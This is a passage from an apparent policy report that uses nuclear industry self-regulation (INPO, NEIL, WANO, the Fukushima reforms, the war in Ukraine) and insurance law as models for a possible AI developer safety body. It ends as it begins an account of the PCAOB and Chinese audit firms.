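A utility owes its share under Price-Anderson whether or not it belongs to INPO, so the Act does not directly penalise non-members, but it gives all the other operators a reason to do so. Even without the Act, a careless company could hurt them by damaging the industry's reputation, but that harm is hard to measure and each operator can easily leave the problem to others. The Act adds a possible bill of $158 million per reactor, which is easier to explain to a board of directors.

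Three Mile Island was much too small to trigger such a bill under the present limits. The insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million of cover available at the time. Operators therefore worry about an accident much worse for the public than the one that led them to found INPO. The limit also weakens their incentive to prevent the very worst accidents, since they pay nothing more under the scheme for damage beyond it.

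### Pressure from other chief executives

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, includes a passage, quoted by the spill commission, in which officials recalled that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. Rees thought the industry united partly because it recognised unsafe utilities as a threat from within.

The chief executives must meet every year to discuss INPO's evaluations. There were 26 chief executives at the time of the spill commission's report. INPO's president told them in a private room how every site had scored, and the head of a company with a very poor score had to explain it on the spot. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

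During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had dealt with specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Such delays are costly, so these companies were doing more than making promises to their peers.

The spill commission cites an analysis that credits similar pressure among chemical executives for the success of Responsible Care. But the statistical studies found that the programme did not make members' plants cleaner. One difference is that chemical firms originally assessed themselves, while nuclear executives discuss the findings of outside inspectors. Nuclear executives also know that their own companies may have to pay for an accident at a competitor's plant, and that NEIL's insurance premiums partly reflect INPO's scores.

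The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants without enough rigour or scepticism. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it. Compulsory membership does not solve that problem, and an operator that cannot leave may put more effort into making the inspections lenient.

### Peach Bottom

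INPO built its reputation at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters detailing its concerns further. The company was an INPO member throughout this period.

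In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the order. Philadelphia Electric had to give the NRC a recovery plan before it could restart the plant. INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed. INPO also criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

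Most of the pressure on the company seems to have come from the NRC's order. INPO had pressed the company for more than two years without getting an adequate response, and it had no legal power to close the plant. Once the plant was shut, the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart it. An unfavorable verdict from INPO's panel could now prolong the shutdown, which made it much harder to ignore.

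But INPO had identified the trouble early, and its panel could judge the company's managers with authority because its members had experience running similar plants. Without the panel's advice, the NRC might have accepted a weaker recovery plan, or the company might have replaced equipment and procedures but kept the same executives. People in the industry concluded that INPO had "a great deal of clout". Much of that clout came from the chance that the NRC would act on INPO's reports.

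In the commission's account of the case, NEIL played no part. The threat of losing insurance may have kept Philadelphia Electric in INPO, but it did not make the company run its plant well. A safety body needs a way to punish careless members as well as to stop firms from leaving, and at Peach Bottom the regulator imposed the punishment.

### Conditions peculiar to nuclear power

INPO had unusual advantages. It had few members, and their plants were large, fixed and already subject to detailed federal regulation. The plants used a few known designs, so operators could often learn something useful about their own plants from a fault at another. Many utilities also had no direct competitor in the areas where they sold electricity, and state regulators set their prices to cover approved costs. These utilities could pass much of their safety spending on to customers, and they lost no sales by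 telling another utility how to prevent an accident.

The spill commission examined these differences when it considered a similar body for offshore oil. Drilling companies range from global corporations to small independent firms, and they constantly move to new places and try new equipment. Michael Bromwich, who then headed the federal agency for offshore drilling, warned that these companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see confidential technology. Antitrust law was another concern, and Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* said it is less of a problem for regulated utilities than for oil companies.

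The commission still recommended an industry safety institute for offshore drilling. It noted that companies need federal leases to drill on the outer continental shelf, and that the government could make participation a condition. Some commissioners thought it might be necessary to require membership before firms could drill in areas regulators considered risky, according to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010). In their view, legal compulsion could make up for some of the cohesion the oil industry lacked.

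Rees's account of the industry before Three Mile Island shows that nuclear operators were not always cohesive, and not all of them have regulated revenue today. NRG, whose subsidiary owned 44 per cent of the South Texas plant when Clark wrote, sells power in a competitive wholesale market, and the plant stayed within the INPO system. INPO's inspection methods may depend heavily on trust between companies that do not compete. The requirement to join depends more on a licence and an insurer, and another industry could have both without resembling the electricity industry.

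AI developers differ even more from the utilities in some respects. There are only a few at the frontier, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, and technical secrets are a large part of their advantage. An inspector on loan from a rival lab might learn how to copy a valuable training method. An AI safety body could hire permanent inspectors instead, but it would lose some of the up-to-date expertise that visiting engineers bring to INPO.

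### Insurers' retreat from AI

An insurer could compel AI developers to join a safety body only if they needed its insurance, and many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this retreat. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed requests in 2026 to exclude AI from their upcoming policies. In April the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests.

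Some of the exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to reject any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover on a plaintiff's allegation alone. Insurers do not always apply an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Separately, the labs that build AI cannot buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while it faced claims for billions. Specialist insurers sell AI policies, sometimes after checking how the customer manages its systems, but they cover each customer for only up to $25 million to $50 million.

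CSIS gives two main reasons for insurers' caution. The first is that a single flaw in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, but insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. The second is that insurers know too little about which models their customers use and whether the promised safeguards exist. NEIL has much less trouble with the second problem, partly because it can see INPO's assessments. A safety body for AI might therefore give insurers as much help as it received from them.

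An insurer that excludes AI gives up this kind of influence, because it has no policy it could threaten to cancel. Its refusal would stop a developer only if someone else required the developer to have insurance. In shipping, nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability cover, and in 2012 the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying its cargoes access to that insurance.

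Business customers already play a small part of this role for AI. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies. But these policies have modest limits and exclude disasters such as war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could meet every customer's insurance requirement and still have almost no cover for the accidents that most concern a safety body.

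### Developers that could not pay for the damage

Compulsory insurance has another purpose when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court cannot collect money the company does not have. The company therefore has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents.

In an invented example, a developer with $1 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the developer cannot lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. A precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $10 million of expected damage. It would save the developer only $500,000, so the developer does not take it.

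If the law required the developer to insure against the full $20 billion, a fair premium would be $20 million. The precaution would save the developer $10 million in premiums, so it would be willing to spend $5 million on it. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, and if the policy is large enough. A fair premium for $300 million of cover would be $300,000, so halving the risk would save the developer just $150,000.

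Trout uses $20 billion as a rough upper limit on what commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay that much, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers were more likely to be judgment-proof. His figures date from 2025, when he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and said it was growing aggressively. Revenue does not measure how much a firm could pay victims, but a developer that is judgment-proof one year may be able to pay the next.

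Trout expects insurance to do more about other problems at the richest developers. A lab competing for customers may neglect safety research that would also benefit its rivals, and its founders may be too optimistic about rare disasters. An accident comparable to Three Mile Island would also hurt every lab's reputation. A good insurer could counteract these problems.

Insurance can also increase risk, because a company that no longer bears its own losses may become careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when their inspections, conditions and prices more than offset moral hazard. In competitive markets, they may have little reason to try. An insurer that pays for safety research can lose customers to a cheaper rival that benefits from the same research, and a new insurer may charge too little to grow its business.

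Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual like NEIL. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, understand the technology and can put pressure on each other. He would require developers to insure only against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, because customers and existing liability law already discourage many smaller failures. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance in this field, but he says it did not fund the research.

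NEIL's structure would be hard to apply to so few companies. Price-Anderson spreads about $15 billion over 95 reactors, or $158 million each. For the same total, five AI labs would owe $3 billion each. Alphabet could afford that, but a smaller member might go bankrupt and leave the others to pay its share. Labs that use similar methods could also have accidents for the same reason at about the same time, just when the mutual needed their contributions.

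Setting the premium would also be difficult. Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, despite having few examples, because they knew what kind of disaster to expect. They did much worse with terrorism before the September 2001 attacks, which they had not anticipated at all. AI could produce either kind of risk. An insurer might model a cyberattack with some confidence but miss a type of accident nobody had imagined.

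### What the law would have to require first

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance like that of nuclear operators. CSIS objects that the Price-Anderson Act covers only about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. The table compares the nuclear arrangement with the position of American AI developers.

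| | Nuclear operators | AI developers | Missing legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | NRC licence | No federal licence | License or register the developers that the rule should cover |
| Compulsory insurance | $1.06 billion for each site | No such duty for catastrophes | Set an amount and a penalty for being uninsured |
| Insurer | NEIL | Several specialists with low limits | Help to create a mutual, perhaps with public money behind it |
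| Membership of a safety body | A condition of NEIL's cover | No comparable condition | Let the insurer impose one without breaking antitrust law |

Licensing or registration has to come first, because without it a developer that lost its insurance could keep operating. The law would have to define which developers it covers and give a regulator the power to stop uninsured ones from training or selling their models. NEIL has influence because the NRC has that kind of power over reactors.

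The law would also have to specify what the insurance covers. NEIL pays to clean up the operator's own site, but most of the damage from a serious AI accident would probably fall on other people. A developer needs liability insurance only to the extent that courts can hold it responsible. Trout recalls in his later article that *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), his paper on the nuclear precedent, argued for holding developers liable for a narrow set of catastrophes without proof of negligence. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit. Victims would not have to work out which of several companies had been careless, and the insurer would know the most it could owe.

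Copying the NRC's wording would be a mistake. The NRC requires coverage of $1.06 billion or whatever amount private insurers generally offer, whichever is less. That is reasonable when NEIL readily sells more than the minimum. But if an AI lab can buy at most about $300 million of coverage, the same wording would reduce its obligation to that amount, and would reduce it further whenever insurers became more nervous.

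American space law deals with this problem by combining private insurance with public money. According to SWK's online review *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a launch company must insure against claims by the public up to the maximum probable loss that the federal regulator calculates. Required coverage is capped at $500 million or the most that insurers offer at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower. The government may then pay up to $1.5 billion more, adjusted for inflation. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. Such a guarantee would make insurers more willing to take part but would also reduce their reason to prevent the worst accidents, unless the government charged for the risk.

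Self-insurance could defeat the arrangement. SWK notes that American airlines can meet their insurance requirement by setting aside enough of their own money. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored a related option, a captive, which is an insurer owned by the firm it insures. A captive is unlikely to cancel its owner's policy if the owner leaves a safety body. Trout would bar pure captives for this type of cover.

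Competitors who jointly own an insurer and use it to exclude a rival could face an antitrust suit. Congress protected FINRA's members from such suits by writing their system of self-regulation into law, and it would probably have to do something similar for AI. An excluded developer would also need somewhere to appeal, as brokers have.

A Congress willing to do all this could leave out the insurer and make membership a direct condition of the licence, as it did with brokers. That would be simpler and would not depend on finding anyone willing to insure AI. The advantage of a mutual insurer is that its owners would lose money if the safety body became too lenient. That incentive would be valuable in an industry-run body, but it would exist only if the mutual held enough of the risk for a bad inspection to hurt it financially.

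## How WANO reached nuclear operators abroad

American nuclear operators stay in INPO largely because they need a federal licence and the insurance that goes with it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has no statute, licence or insurer to keep operators in. Yet almost every company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it, including state enterprises from both sides of the Cold War. WANO has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors.

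As members, these companies received practical help and could reject WANO's advice. That made them easy to recruit, but it also meant WANO could do little about a dangerous plant whose owner would not act.

### The approach to the Soviet operators

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Western utilities now had a strong interest in the safety of Soviet plants, but no power over them. The British nuclear executive John Collier worried that an accident at Kozloduy in Bulgaria or Smolensk in Russia could threaten nuclear power around the world, according to his obituary in The Independent.

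Lord Marshall of Goring, a physicist, chaired the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that generated most of the electricity in England and Wales. He publicly explained what had gone wrong at Chernobyl and how Soviet and Western ideas of nuclear safety differed. *The Outcome of the Accident*, a British account from the time, describes three plans he discussed with the head of the Soviet delegation: a workshop on how people interact with a plant's controls, a meeting on decontamination, and joint medical work. All three were useful to both sides and required neither to accept the other's rules.

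American and Soviet officials were also visiting each other's nuclear sites. An American delegation went to the Soviet Union in March 1987, and a Soviet group toured the United States that October. *Visitors Say Their Own Standards Must Be Improved*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted one of the Soviet visitors as telling reporters that both countries had been through "very painful experiences". Three Mile Island made it easier for the Americans to offer help without claiming that only Soviet plants had accidents.

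World Nuclear Power Museum's *First Chairman*, a 2024 book of recollections about Marshall, names him among WANO's initiators, along with the American utility executive William Lee and the Soviet minister of atomic energy, Nikolai Lukonin. The book is a tribute that WANO supported, so it may exaggerate Marshall's part, although The Independent's obituary also credits his efforts. Lukonin's support was probably indispensable. The Soviet state owned the country's plants, so a minister could bring in dozens of reactors at once, while Western organisers had to persuade many separate companies.

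WANO held its founding meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. The Los Angeles Times article *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* quotes organisers as saying that nearly all of the 150 authorities operating nuclear plants, from 31 countries, had come to sign the charter. Other accounts give about 140 delegates from 29 countries. Marshall, who became WANO's first chairman, told the meeting it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

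The founders wanted utilities to exchange information faster, share a database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that they also hoped to improve the industry's public image. The American chemical industry had a similar hope when it launched Responsible Care five months later.

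Governments left room for WANO. In autumn 1989, when the NRC was already explaining its approach to regulation to the Soviets, an American official outside the agency wrote to it that the main exchange on operational safety should preferably be between American industry and the Soviets. A Soviet plant manager could speak more freely to another plant manager than to a foreign government.

### Four regional centres

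WANO copied many of its programmes from INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. It did not copy INPO's single headquarters. If WANO had been run from Atlanta, the Soviet Union would have had to open its plants to an American organisation three years after Chernobyl, and few Western utilities would have accepted an association run from Moscow.

The founders set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a small coordinating office in London. Each centre answers to a regional governing board for the quality of its work and to London for carrying out the main governing board's policies. Every regional board has representatives on the main board. A WANO chart shows that each company or organisation has one member in the general assembly. A Soviet operator could therefore deal mainly with a centre in its own capital and still help write the common rules.

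People from different countries also held senior positions at WANO. At its 2011 general meeting, for example, Vladimir Asmolov of the Russian operator Rosenergoatom succeeded He Yu, from a Chinese company, as president.

The arrangement gave foreigners access to plants in the Soviet bloc and its successor states. Tom Mitchell, a former head of Ontario Power Generation who later chaired WANO, recalled visiting Russia's Kola plant, north of the Arctic Circle, for a peer review. But under regional control, the companies that govern a centre also own the plants it reviews, and neighbours with similar reactors and training may overlook the same faults. The Paris and Moscow centres carried out WANO's first joint review only in February 2017, at the Rivne plant in Ukraine, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

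### What members gave and received

Operators that signed the charter agreed to share information on running their plants safely and to give details of mishaps, as the Nebraska utility OPPD recounts in *Flashback Fort Calhoun classroom*. An operator whose pump failed in an unexpected way would report it so that others with the same pump could check theirs. The report took little effort to write and could prevent an accident at another company.

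Exchange visits began early. In September 1991 Anatoly Kontsevoy, the director of the Moscow Centre, watched an INPO evaluation at OPPD's Fort Calhoun plant. The following summer, the managers of operations, training, maintenance and health physics at the Hatch plant in Georgia were among those who travelled to Smolensk. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* reports that Smolensk's three reactors were RBMKs, the Chernobyl type. Engineers from San Onofre in California and Balakovo in Russia also visited each other's plants. Hosts had little to fear from such a visit. A spokesman for San Onofre's owner stressed that the purpose was "not for the evaluation of the plant", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Russian Group Visits San Onofre Facility*.

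WANO began collecting performance indicators in 1990. By 1995, utilities worldwide were reporting ten indicators, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1995), so a manager could compare a plant's record with those of plants abroad. WANO added technical support missions in 1998, in which visiting experts help with a problem the host has chosen.

Peer reviews require more of a plant. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) described how they worked at the time. The host plant requested the review, and WANO treated the station manager as the customer. A team with experience of similar jobs watched the staff at work and noted where they fell short of the plant's own standards or the industry's. The team agreed which observations were important, grouped them and wrote a report of findings and recommendations. It kept the staff informed throughout, and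 the plant then made its own improvements.

WANO always kept its review results confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had offered similar reviews since 1982, but governments had to request them and the findings often became public. Wahlström and colleagues thought this tended to produce "quite diplomatic" reports. A manager who expects the findings to appear in a newspaper has a reason to hide problems from the reviewers. Confidentiality removes that reason, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether the plant has fixed its problems.

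An international team carried out the first WANO peer review in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, a plant with Soviet-designed reactors. By early 2000 half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted one, and WANO conducted its 200th in 2003, at the South Ukraine plant. Wahlström and colleagues reported that every operating plant was expected to have hosted a review by 2005. WANO made hosting one an obligation of membership in 2006, but it announced full coverage only on 1 February 2010, about 18 years after the first review and almost 21 after the founding meeting. Even then, its managing director, George Felgate, said that every nuclear unit had "voluntarily signed up", as Dalton (2010) reported in *WANO Peer Review Milestone ‘A Significant Accomplishment’*.

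### Advice that a member can refuse

In the earlier inequality, m was large and c was small for WANO, so operators joined even though L was close to zero. Members could decide which recommendations to follow, which kept c, the burden of membership, small.

Suppose a plant spends $1 million a year on dues and staff time and receives advice worth $3 million (all figures are invented). It joins without any threat because membership benefits it. Reviewers then find it needs a $200 million upgrade, which would save the owner $50 million in expected losses and save people and companies elsewhere another $400 million. The upgrade is clearly worth doing, but it would leave the owner $150 million worse off. The owner can refuse it, remain a member and keep receiving advice.

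Some owners act on painful criticism. According to Wahlström and colleagues, the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro reviewed all its nuclear plants in the 1990s and, as a result, shut several of them for long periods. But if an owner will not act, somebody has to pay it about $150 million or threaten it with an expected loss of that size. After the Cold War, Western governments tried both methods on the operators of Soviet-designed reactors.

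### Western money and the price of joining the EU

In 1992 the G7 leaders agreed on a programme to make these reactors safer. Donors set up a Nuclear Safety Account at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development the next year, and the European Union and individual countries ran their own programmes. They paid for equipment, training and safety studies that many operators could not afford after the Soviet economy collapsed.

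Much of this help went to the same plants that WANO was helping. PNNL (1996), an American government laboratory, described a joint Swedish and American project to keep technical records at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in line with its actual equipment. The plant had two RBMK reactors. That autumn, WANO representatives joined operators and regulators from former Soviet countries at a workshop in Sweden on safety culture. Any improvement in how Ignalina's staff ran the plant in 1997 could therefore have been due partly to WANO, the Swedes, the Americans and the Lithuanian regulator.

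Money did not always get a reactor closed. When Bulgaria accepted the Nuclear Safety Account's grant for Kozloduy, it agreed to shut the plant's four oldest reactors later in the 1990s, once other sources could replace their power. It kept all four running beyond the agreed dates.

The EU could offer Bulgaria membership, which it wanted much more. For three countries, the EU made membership conditional on closing the reactors it considered impossible to upgrade at reasonable cost.

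| Plant | Reactors | Country joined the EU | Reactors closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | 2004 | End of 2004 and end of 2009 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 | 2004 | End of 2006 and end of 2008 |
| Kozloduy 1 to 4, Bulgaria | 4 | 2007 | Two at the end of 2002 and two at the end of 2006 |

All three governments gave up valuable plants. Ignalina supplied most of the electricity generated in Lithuania. In an October 2008 referendum, a large majority of voters wanted to keep it open, but turnout was too low for the result to count, and its second reactor closed on schedule. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the Slovak government announced that it would restart the reactor it had just shut at Bohunice. The European Commission warned that this would break the country's accession treaty, and the reactor stayed shut.

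The EU also helped cover the cost, committing about €3.8 billion to the three countries for 1999 to 2020, mainly to dismantle the reactors and partly to replace their energy. In the invented example, this would be like offering the owner some of the missing $150 million while threatening to exclude its country from a market worth far more.

Some of the closures may have been unnecessary. The operators had spent heavily on improving Bohunice V1 and Kozloduy's third and fourth reactors, and Bulgarian supporters of the Kozloduy reactors pointed to a favourable IAEA review in 2002. An old design with good upgrades may be safer than its reputation, but the EU's blanket condition left little room for that argument. The closures show the EU's power over candidate countries more clearly than they show how much each closure improved safety.

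The EU had no such power over Russia, which was not seeking membership. Russia still runs RBMKs, including those at Smolensk. WANO could bring the managers of Hatch to Smolensk to help the staff there learn from them, but nobody abroad could make Russia close the plant. Ukraine's case fell between the two. It shut Chernobyl's last working reactor in December 2000, after a 1995 agreement with the G7 and the European Commission that promised financial help.

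Governments also adopted a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in 1994, and it came into force in 1996. It requires each country to have a licensing system and a regulator that is effectively separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power. A country that cannot bring an existing plant up to standard must plan to shut it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date. Countries report on their progress and question each other at meetings at least every three years.

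The convention contains no penalties, so at the international level it resembles a WANO for governments. Its main force comes from domestic law, because a country that follows it has a regulator that can withdraw a licence and so impose the large L that WANO cannot.

WANO, like INPO, has almost no non-members to study, so nobody can cleanly separate its effect from these other influences. It probably helped most with the daily running of plants, where following a visitor's advice costs little and often saves the owner money. States paid for much of the expensive equipment, and the EU closed eight reactors, at least some of which their owners would otherwise have kept running.

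### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. WANO had announced 13 months earlier that every commercial plant in the world had received a peer review.

WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran a plant, but the critical weakness at Fukushima was physical. The site's defences were too low for the wave, and water flooded most of the backup generators. WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted to gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, stored fuel and, to some extent, design, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. Its defence is partly fair, because reviewers had no instructions to reassess the sea wall. But WANO's members had decided what reviewers should look at, and they had left out the subjects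 most likely to lead to expensive construction.

WANO quickly asked its members to check whether their plants could survive events worse than they were designed for, including a total loss of power. Felgate told a conference that every plant except the two at Fukushima had answered by the deadline of 13 May 2011 (World Nuclear News, *Accident mitigation*, 2011). This is strong evidence that members cooperate when asked to inspect their own plants and describe the gaps. The replies could not show who would repair those gaps, which costs more than reporting them.

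Felgate also said that reviewing each plant every six years, as was then expected, was not enough, and that WANO needed to hold members to their commitments more actively. In October 2011 the members met in Shenzhen, China, and voted unanimously for reforms. WANO (2015) described the resulting changes in its annual review.

| | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Full peer review | Expected every six years | Required every four years, with a follow-up after two |
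| Subjects | Mainly operations | Also emergency preparedness, severe accidents, stored fuel and some design information |
| Company headquarters | No regular review | A review every six years, with the first due by the end of 2017 |
| Overall rating | None | A rating of the plant's nuclear safety risk, from September 2014 |

The new schedule meant far more work. If there were 180 plants to review, a six-year cycle would need 30 reviews a year, while a four-year cycle would need 45, plus 45 follow-up visits. WANO increased its staff and decided that reviews by INPO or its Japanese counterpart could count towards the requirement if they met certain criteria.

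WANO also put more effort into reviewing new reactors just before they started. The first such reviews took place in 2003 at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne in Ukraine. WANO's slides list them among the measures adopted in 2011, and in September 2012 it announced an office dedicated to them in Hong Kong, close to where most new reactors were being built. A review at this stage can catch poor training before the reactor produces any power. The national regulator still decides whether the reactor may start.

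WANO's teams read design information to help them decide what to examine, but WANO does not evaluate a reactor's design or recommend changes to it, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). A team might therefore ask whether staff could cope with a flood that overtopped the sea wall without telling the owner to build a higher wall.

Evidence of compliance comes almost entirely from WANO, which later stated that it and its members had "successfully delivered" all 12 of the projects that followed Fukushima. This shows that WANO changed its programmes, but not how many plants were reviewed on time or corrected the problems reviewers found. Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking.

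Penalties are even harder to trace. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011), a post on a nuclear news blog, reported that sanctions would apply to members who did not comply, but none of the 12 projects in WANO's 2015 review deals with sanctions. Since Fukushima, WANO has given chief executives a number that ranks their plant's performance, a representative told Nuclear Engineering International in *Building on the past*. The ranking may embarrass an executive in front of peers, but unlike INPO's scores, it has no known effect on insurance premiums.

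By 2025 WANO was changing its approach again, from relying on a full review every few years to contacting each member more regularly. Frequent contact should reveal a plant's decline sooner, although the owner would still decide what to do about it.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when both countries had nuclear operators in WANO. Russian forces seized the closed Chernobyl plant and, in March, Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. The two plants belonged to WANO's Moscow Centre, as Ukrainian plants had since 1989.

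On 31 March 2022 WANO's governing board moved Energoatom, the Ukrainian state operator, and all its plants to the Paris Centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). Energoatom had already planned to leave its previous centre, and in October 2019 it agreed with the chairmen of both centres that Paris would take over its peer reviews from 2022. The invasion led to a full transfer.

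The Chernobyl plant, which is separate from Energoatom, asked for the same transfer. In *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, the plant complained that the Moscow Centre had issued no statement condemning Russia's actions. It wanted to sever relations with Moscow but remain in WANO. The regional structure allowed Ukraine to do this, as it had earlier allowed the Soviet Union to join without submitting to the Americans.

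Ukrainians have continued to take part in WANO's work. Energoatom's *From Khmelnytskyi NPP to international experience at WANO* (2025) reports that Viktor Royko, on loan from the company, led a support mission on training at the Cruas plant in France in March 2025. Energoatom's *Rivne NPP specialist took part in WANO international seminar held in Paris* (2026) reports that a Rivne engineer attended a seminar there in January 2026 on the centre's new method of monitoring performance.

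Zaporizhzhia is a much harder case. It has six of the 15 reactors that moved to the Paris Centre with Energoatom, and Russia still occupies it. The loss of the plant is the main reason Ukraine's nuclear output has fallen by almost 40 per cent since 2021, according to Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* (2026), which summarises an annual report on the industry.

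European nuclear regulators regard Energoatom as the only legitimate licence holder for the Zaporizhzhia plant (World Nuclear News, *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*). Energoatom says nobody can safely restart the plant under occupation (Ukrinform, *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant cannot be restarted under occupation*). It also says it has sent licensed Zaporizhzhia staff to programmes at WANO's Paris Centre to keep up their skills (Energoatom, *Ukrainian nuclear scientists were applauded, foreign colleagues called them heroes*).

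WANO's methods depend on the cooperation of whoever controls the site. Energoatom can agree to a peer review of Zaporizhzhia, but it cannot give the team access. The occupiers could admit a team, but dealing with them as the operator would undermine Energoatom's claim to be the operator. The plant formally moved from another regional centre to the Paris Centre in March 2022, but this gave the Paris Centre no control over what happened there.

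### Whether to keep Russia in

Moscow remained one of WANO's four regional centres when Mitchell handed the chairmanship to José Gago in 2025. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, Mitchell said he was proud that the industry had "remained united" through the pandemic and the war. Gago wanted to protect plant workers from "political noise". More than 400 people from 38 countries attended WANO's general meeting in Tokyo in late September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026).

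In January 2026, Ukraine's energy minister called for Russia's suspension from the IAEA's Board of Governors, arguing that a state that deliberately undermines nuclear safety should not help govern the agency (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine calls for Russia's removal from IAEA governing board*, 2026). The same argument could apply to WANO. If an operator can remain a member after its government seizes another member's plant, membership may give that operator unearned respectability.

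The practical argument for keeping Russia in WANO is that expelling it would end the visits and event reports through which foreign operators learn about Russian reactors, without closing any of those reactors. Russian staff would also lose access to foreign experience. The harm could spread to other countries that are building reactors with Russian technology, because their future operators will need to know about faults in similar Russian plants. According to LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026), 29 of the reactors under construction worldwide use Russian technology, and 22 of those are outside Russia.

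The case for including Russian operators seems stronger than the case for excluding them if WANO's only purpose is to prevent accidents and those operators still report honestly. Outsiders cannot judge whether they do. An operator that supplied false or selective reports would be a free rider inside the association.

### Members who refuse

The threat of expulsion gives WANO little leverage over its members, even in peacetime. The operator that most deserves expulsion probably runs the plant that most needs outside advice, and an accident there would hurt all other operators, so a threat to expel it is hard to believe. If it does not value the advice, it would also lose almost nothing by leaving.

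INPO faces some of the same difficulty, but it can tell the NRC about a serious problem, and the NRC can close the plant. WANO promises confidentiality to the operators it reviews, and it works in more than 30 countries, whose regulators differ in skill and independence. If WANO routinely reported bad plants to those regulators, some operators would hide their problems from reviewers or stop inviting reviews. But a regulator that has missed a fault may never hear of it if WANO stays silent.

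An association on WANO's model might attract rival AI developers, including Chinese labs, if it offered useful information about accidents and let each country keep its own centre. On those terms, members would probably submit reports and accept visits. But to stop a member from running a dangerous system, the association would need a government that had authority over that member and knew about the danger.

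## How Chinese audit firms were opened to American inspection

WANO could advise foreign operators but could not make them follow its advice. American audit inspectors had even less success in China, where the authorities kept them out for more than a decade. They got in after Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of Chinese companies whose auditors they could not inspect. Such a rule is a market-access condition, a requirement that a firm must meet before it may sell something in a country, in this case its shares.

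### An audit regulator with foreign reach

Companies that list shares in the United States must publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. Until 2002, American auditors largely supervised themselves. The big firms reviewed each other's work under their professional institute's programme, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time Andersen's client Enron collapsed. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

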